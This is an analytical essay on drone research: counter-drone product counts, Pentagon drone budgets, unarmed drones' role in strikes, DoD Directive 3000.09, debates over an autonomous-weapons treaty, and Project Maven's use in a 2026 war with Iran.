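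Of the 537 products, 175 only detect drones, 214 only stop them, and 148 do both or can with an optional part. The most common detectors pick up radio signals (159 products) or use radar (147). Many products have cameras that detect a drone's shape or heat, and 34 recognize the sound of its motors. To stop a drone, 259 products jam its radio link or satellite navigation. Far fewer feed it false signals (31), catch it in a net (27), damage it with a laser (18) or ram it with another drone (8).

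Holland Michel compiled the list from news stories, brochures, press releases and other public material. An entry is therefore good evidence that a company is advertising a product but weak evidence that the product works. He asked manufacturers how their systems had performed in real use, and none would give details. US security officials told him that a large proportion of the systems offered to the government did not perform as advertised. No international standards existed for the equipment, so products with similar specifications could perform very differently in practice.

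The few public test results were discouraging. In 2017, a US military organization held a five-day exercise in which companies tried their products on drones about 200 meters away. The organizers reported that the drones were "very resilient against damage" and that most of the products needed more development.

Even a counter-drone product that works as advertised may not solve the buyer's problem. Holland Michel gave the example of a system that identifies drones at 750 meters. A drone flying toward a crowd at 15 meters per second would leave operators 50 seconds to decide whether it is hostile and whether stopping it would endanger the people below. At the 2019 Super Bowl, an FBI team was "seconds away" from stopping a drone that turned out to be filming with permission. In the United States, only four federal departments had the authority to stop drones, so a local police force could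 buy a jammer without having clear authority to use it.

The totals are best read as a measure of commercial interest. Holland Michel never presented them as a measure of defensive capability, and much of his report is about what can go wrong. He credits PRIO's program on counter-drone systems in the acknowledgments with making the project possible, so Norwegian defense money evidently supported the Center's work.

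### Pentagon budgets

Gettinger started counting the Pentagon's drone spending because he could not find comprehensive, reliable public figures, according to the radio station WAMC. He used the budget justification books, in which the military describes each project it wants Congress to fund. He added up the lines for buying drones, developing them and building facilities for them, but left out operating costs and salaries. His totals are probably too low because he could not see classified lines and skipped lines that mix drones with a lot of other technology.

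He published three studies: Gettinger (2016), in *Drone Spending in the Fiscal Year 2017 Defense Budget*; Gettinger (2017), in *Drones in the Defense Budget*; and Gettinger (2018), in *Summary of Drone Spending in the FY 2019 Defense Budget Request*. Each revised the picture of the year before:

| Request for fiscal year | Total when first published | Total by the next study's figures | Autonomy when first published | Autonomy in the next study |
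|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $4.46 billion | $5.58 billion | no overall figure | not given |
| 2018 | $6.97 billion | about $7.5 billion | $457 million | $834 million |
| 2019 | $9.39 billion | no later study | $866 million | no later study |

The $5.58 billion is calculated from two numbers in the 2017 study, which does not state it directly. Gettinger put the drone budget that Congress approved for 2017 at $5.746 billion, $162 million more than the Pentagon had requested. His first estimate of the request was more than $1.1 billion lower. Since both figures are for the same request, the difference must come mostly from a wider search. The increase from 2017 to 2018 is 56 percent when calculated from the published totals, but 25 percent by the later figures.

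Even so, spending was clearly rising. In 2013 the Pentagon predicted it would spend $3.7 billion on drones in fiscal 2018, a little over half of what Gettinger found in the request. Part of that gap may come from different definitions, because his total includes $401 million for counter-drone systems. Congress later cut the 2019 request by about $400 million, but the result was still the largest drone budget the Center had tracked, according to C4ISRNET's *After cuts, 2019 drone budget still largest ever for Pentagon*.

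For 2019, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, an industry group, counted $9.6 billion for drones, including $1.5 billion for countering them, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon's latest budget is its largest counter-drone budget ever* (2018). Its total differs from Gettinger's by about 2 percent, but its counter-drone figure is more than 40 percent higher than his $1.05 billion, so his totals are more reliable than the categories within them.

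This matters most for autonomy. In the 2017 study, Gettinger traced spending on autonomy, swarms and teamwork between people and machines from $211 million in fiscal 2013 to $457 million in the 2018 request. His next study lists $866 million for 2019, up 4 percent from a new 2018 figure of $834 million. Measured against the 2018 figure in the earlier study, the rise would be 89 percent.

Some of the revision came from the Pentagon's budget books, which can include past spending on projects that earlier editions did not list. For example, Hoover, a project to apply machine learning to vehicle sensors, technically received money in 2018 but first appeared in the 2019 books. Gettinger may also have moved projects between categories, since his 2018 figures for ground and sea vehicles fell by about $125 million. Both studies indicate that spending on autonomy was growing, but they don't establish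 how fast. They also leave out autonomy research within the budgets of particular drones, so actual spending was higher.

Project Maven uses commercial artificial intelligence to identify and track objects in drone video, so that analysts have less footage to review. Its funding rose from $60 million in 2018 to about $109 million in the 2019 request.

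## Case studies of unarmed drones and the argument about autonomous weapons

Project Maven's software finds objects but does not fire weapons, and people decide what to do about what it finds. In *Unarmed and Dangerous*, Holland Michel argued that the debate on drones and autonomous weapons largely ignored machines that help to kill indirectly in this way.

### The argument

Holland Michel began with two attacks from August 2014. In Pakistan, a US drone fired up to four missiles at a house in Datta Khel and killed five people. Reuters, the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse and CNN covered it. In eastern Ukraine, a small camera drone appeared over a Ukrainian convoy, and Russian artillery then destroyed more than 200 vehicles. That attack made no global headlines. Holland Michel took the figure of 200 from a *Military Times* article published more than four years later, so it is less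 certain than the contrast suggests.

He argues that most military drones are unarmed, that they nevertheless help other weapons kill, and that autonomy will arrive in them "far sooner" than in armed drones. He adds that the debate on autonomous weapons does not fully account for unarmed drones, and that the Pentagon's policy exempts them outright.

He described six ways in which an unarmed drone can help:

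- Laser designation, or "buddy lasing": the drone marks a target for another aircraft's weapon.
- Target acquisition: it finds, identifies and follows a target.
- Artillery spotting: it shows gunners where the target is and where their shells land.
- Teaming with crewed aircraft: it sends what it sees straight to a pilot's cockpit.
- Communications relay: it connects forces that cannot reach each other directly.
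- Electronic attack: it jams an enemy's radios or radar.

Holland Michel wanted more research and public scrutiny but did not call for any ban. He accepted that a military trying to spare civilians could use these drones to make its strikes more precise.

He also found that export controls are looser for unarmed versions of large drones than for armed ones, even though a buyer can use the unarmed ones to direct strikes by other aircraft. In April 2018, the US State Department loosened the restrictions further by letting manufacturers sell unarmed drones with laser designators directly to foreign militaries.

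### How often drones fire

Holland Michel could confirm armed drones in only 12 of the 95 countries that Gettinger's *Databook* lists as having military drones. A count of countries is a poor measure of the number of aircraft, but even the United States flew far more unarmed drones than armed ones. This first step in the argument was sound in 2020 but is weaker now, because CND Salisbury later counted 48 states with armed medium-altitude drones. Holland Michel also excluded loitering munitions, which would be hard to justify after the war in Ukraine.

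Drones that can carry weapons usually came home without using them:

| Aircraft | Period | Missions | Weapons or strikes | Per 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Predators and Reapers | before 2014 | 42,986 | 1,588 weapons | 3.7 |
| US Predators and Reapers | 2014–2016 | 35,653 | 6,217 weapons | 17.4 |
| British Reapers | October 2014–December 2018 | 2,423 | 398 strikes | 16.4 |
| British jets | October 2014–December 2018 | 2,979 | 1,238 missions with strikes | 41.6 |

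Holland Michel gave the last rate as 43.1 percent, but 1,238 of 2,979 is 41.6 percent. The slip makes no difference to his comparison.

The rates for drones overstate how many missions ended in a strike, since a drone can fire more than once. On December 12, 2017, for example, one British Reaper made three missile attacks and supported seven more by coalition jets. But the American rate more than quadrupled after the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) began in 2014, so the low early rate was not inherent to drone warfare.

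A low firing rate does not show that the missions on which drones did not fire helped other forces to kill. American Predators and Reapers flew combat operations over 127,390 surveillance targets between 2011 and February 2017, but the Air Force did not disclose how many of those operations led to strikes.

The Turkish figures are more direct. During four months of Turkey's campaign in Afrin, in northern Syria, TB2 drones found targets for strikes that killed 680 people, or 17 percent of the campaign's recorded casualties. The TB2s' own strikes killed 449, or 11 percent. These official figures come from Turkey's state-run news agency, and the government had an interest in advertising its drones. They suggest that an armed drone like the TB2 may kill more people by finding targets than by firing at them, which is a little different from a finding about unarmed drones.

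France is a better case, because its Reapers in the Sahel carried no weapons until January 2020. Holland Michel listed nine earlier operations in which they supported attacks by French jets, helicopters or ground troops. Seven have casualty figures, which total about 110. Most of the accounts are from the French military, which described the dead as terrorists. Holland Michel included only disclosed operations that caused casualties, so his list cannot show how often Reaper support led to an attack, or how often the French hit the wrong people.

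Some of his other evidence is about equipment that drones share with crewed aircraft. In 2016, three American communications relays, carried by a fleet that included both business jets and drones, took part in more than 7,000 strikes. A camera system that the Pentagon credited with the killing or capture of more than 1,200 people in Afghanistan flew only on crewed aircraft. These examples show that relays and cameras help to kill, but not how much difference it makes to put them on a drone.

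### Mistaken targets

In September 2016, US Reapers circled a base in Syria for two days, and the Americans concluded that the men there were ISIS fighters. Jets then bombed the base and killed more than 60 Syrian soldiers. In December 2011, an unarmed US Predator filmed a group crossing a mountain pass on the Turkey-Iraq border. Analysts thought they might be Kurdish fighters, and the US military passed the information to Turkey, which launched an airstrike that killed 34 civilians.

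Holland Michel concluded from one case that long surveillance can make a unit too confident about a target, and from the other that a country that shares intelligence from its drones loses control over what happens next. By February 2020, the United States had indefinitely suspended its sharing of drone intelligence with Turkey, as the Center noted in its newsletter.

Both cases are good evidence that a drone can contribute to deaths without firing. But they are not evidence about autonomy, because people appear to have made both mistakes, and software might have either made the same mistakes or caught them.

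### Would autonomy reach unarmed drones first?

Armed forces have a practical reason to automate surveillance. As many as 18 analysts process the intercepted signals from one continuous Reaper patrol, and the largest aerial cameras can follow thousands of targets at once across an area the size of a city. Holland Michel's history of those cameras, *Eyes in the Sky* (2019), has two chapters on software that detects suspicious behavior in aerial video. Several Pentagon agencies had invested heavily in such software, and he expected it to extract more intelligence from the video, faster, while cutting the cost of analysts. It is also easier to introduce than an autonomous weapon, because a person can check a false alarm before anyone gets hurt.

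But "far sooner" was too strong. Three years earlier, in *Loitering Munitions In Focus* (2017), the center's founders had described weapons that combine features of drones and missiles. One of the first was the Israeli Harpy, unveiled in the early 1990s for use against radar installations. It homes in on radar signals without a person choosing the particular target. Newer loitering munitions, many of them marketed for infantry, carry cameras so that a soldier can watch the target and decide when to strike.

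That human role may be shrinking. Bode and Watts, in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examined whether automation in these weapons since the 1980s has changed norms of human control, and called for urgent regulation. Gettinger returned to the subject with a history, *One-Way Attack Drones*. Drone Wars UK reviewed both reports in *Small drones, big problem* and pointed to growing concern about the weapons' autonomy. Autonomy has therefore been developing in surveillance and weapons at the same time.

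Holland Michel had published a broader version of his argument in *Foreign Policy* in January 2020, saying that the debate on autonomous weapons should include some forms of "lethality-enabling AI", whether or not the software was aboard a drone. This version has held up better, because much of the AI that now helps armies choose targets runs on computers on the ground.

### The Pentagon's exemption

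The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version in force when Holland Michel wrote exempted "unarmed, unmanned platforms", according to the standards publisher GlobalSpec, so Holland Michel was right on this point. The 2023 version widened the exemption to all unarmed platforms, whether or not they are crewed or autonomous. It also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

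How much the exemption matters depends on whether a person or a machine decides to fire. In April 2018, the manufacturer AeroVironment demonstrated a surveillance drone, the Puma, that automatically passed a target to a loitering munition, the Switchblade. The Puma is exempt, but the Switchblade is a weapon. If the pair could select and attack a target with no further human action, the Pentagon would almost certainly have to treat the combination as an autonomous weapon. The gap lies in the more common case, in which a machine identifies the target and a person relies on that identification when deciding to fire.

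Deleting the exemption would not close that gap. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. A drone that finds targets for a human gunner would at most count as semi-autonomous. The directive does require a weapon system's data sources to be auditable, which might cover some targeting software. The Pentagon's general principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, apply more widely but are much vaguer.

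Critics of the directive have mostly had other complaints. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive also does not apply to the CIA.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was concerned a quick rewrite could compress testing or limit commanders' judgment over the use of force. In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The 2023 text contains the exemption, but the updated version might not.

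According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive was by then the focus of a dispute in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for bombing with AI. If so, the directive at the center of the dispute leaves out much of the AI involved.

### Should a treaty cover more than weapons?

Governments have held diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. Some have consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026.

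There is a good practical case for limiting the talks to weapons that select and attack targets, because officials and experts still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and adding unarmed systems would give them more to disagree about. A definition that included every drone able to recognize a vehicle might cover consumer quadcopters. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) instead proposes singling out weapons whose use of modern AI creates risks that conventional autonomous weapons do not.

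Many supporters of a treaty also object on moral grounds to a machine making the decision to kill. When a drone only finds the target, a person still makes that decision, as commanders did when they relied on scouts who might be wrong. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that armies have long used technology, from artillery to precision weapons, to put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. In Filler's view, AI in general speeds this up but doesn't change the moral structure of war.

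The reply is that the person's decision may be a formality. +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers in Gaza spent only seconds approving targets that an AI system had recommended, and Responsible Statecraft called this "rubber-stamping". The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts check targets independently. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, instead describes such decisions as shared between people and machines, with each military's practices leaving more or less room for human choice.

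This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks human approval of a strike is enough, but it is a weaker reason to widen the treaty. A wider treaty would have to specify which targeting aids are unacceptable, and some of them make strikes more accurate. Rules on how militaries test these systems and how much time a person must spend on each target would address the problem more directly. Governments could adopt such rules without waiting for the negotiations in Geneva.

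### Later work and influence

After the Center closed, Holland Michel worked on military AI more generally. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), which he wrote for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examines whether people can predict and understand what these systems do. He still saw value in the narrower debate about autonomous weapons, and argued in a Defense One opinion piece that a drone strike in Libya should push governments to settle their definitions and act.

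He returned to his earlier point in a 2023 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, part of which the Genetic Literacy Project republished. He wrote that systems that "merely guide the hand that pulls the trigger" raise harder questions than killer robots because the decision becomes part human and part machine. In 2024, the International Committee of the Red Cross published his *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study of AI in military decision-making. By then, unarmed drones were largely absent from the argument.

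Others had reached similar conclusions independently or earlier. In 2018 the legal scholar Ashley Deeks examined how the US military might use algorithms to decide whom to detain or target. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell remarked that such uses might be more imminent and widespread than autonomous weapons. Pfaff's *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (2020), published in the same month as Holland Michel's *Foreign Policy* article, discussed decision-support systems alongside autonomous weapons. The ethicist Shannon French observed in *War and Technology* that discussions of military AI usually center on autonomous weapons.

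Watson (2026) wrote in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that AI complicates the old assumption that destructive power resides in the weapon. This is close to Holland Michel's position, but the similarity does not show that he influenced Watson. Holland Michel took these concerns to institutions that advise governments, but there is no sign that *Unarmed and Dangerous* changed a government's rules.

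### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven, by then a much larger system run by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The average does not measure how long anyone spent on a decision, because many people work on targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them long before. But the pace raises a reasonable question about how closely people checked each target.

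One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, Newsweek reported. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

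These explanations are compatible. Outdated intelligence can mislead people who use no AI, and a system that processes targets quickly can leave its users less time to notice that the intelligence is old. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, or whether Maven contributed at all. The strike is therefore a reason to investigate targeting software, but it does not yet show that the software failed.

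Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. It had refused to remove safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). As described there, neither safeguard would have ruled out software that recommends a target for a person to approve.
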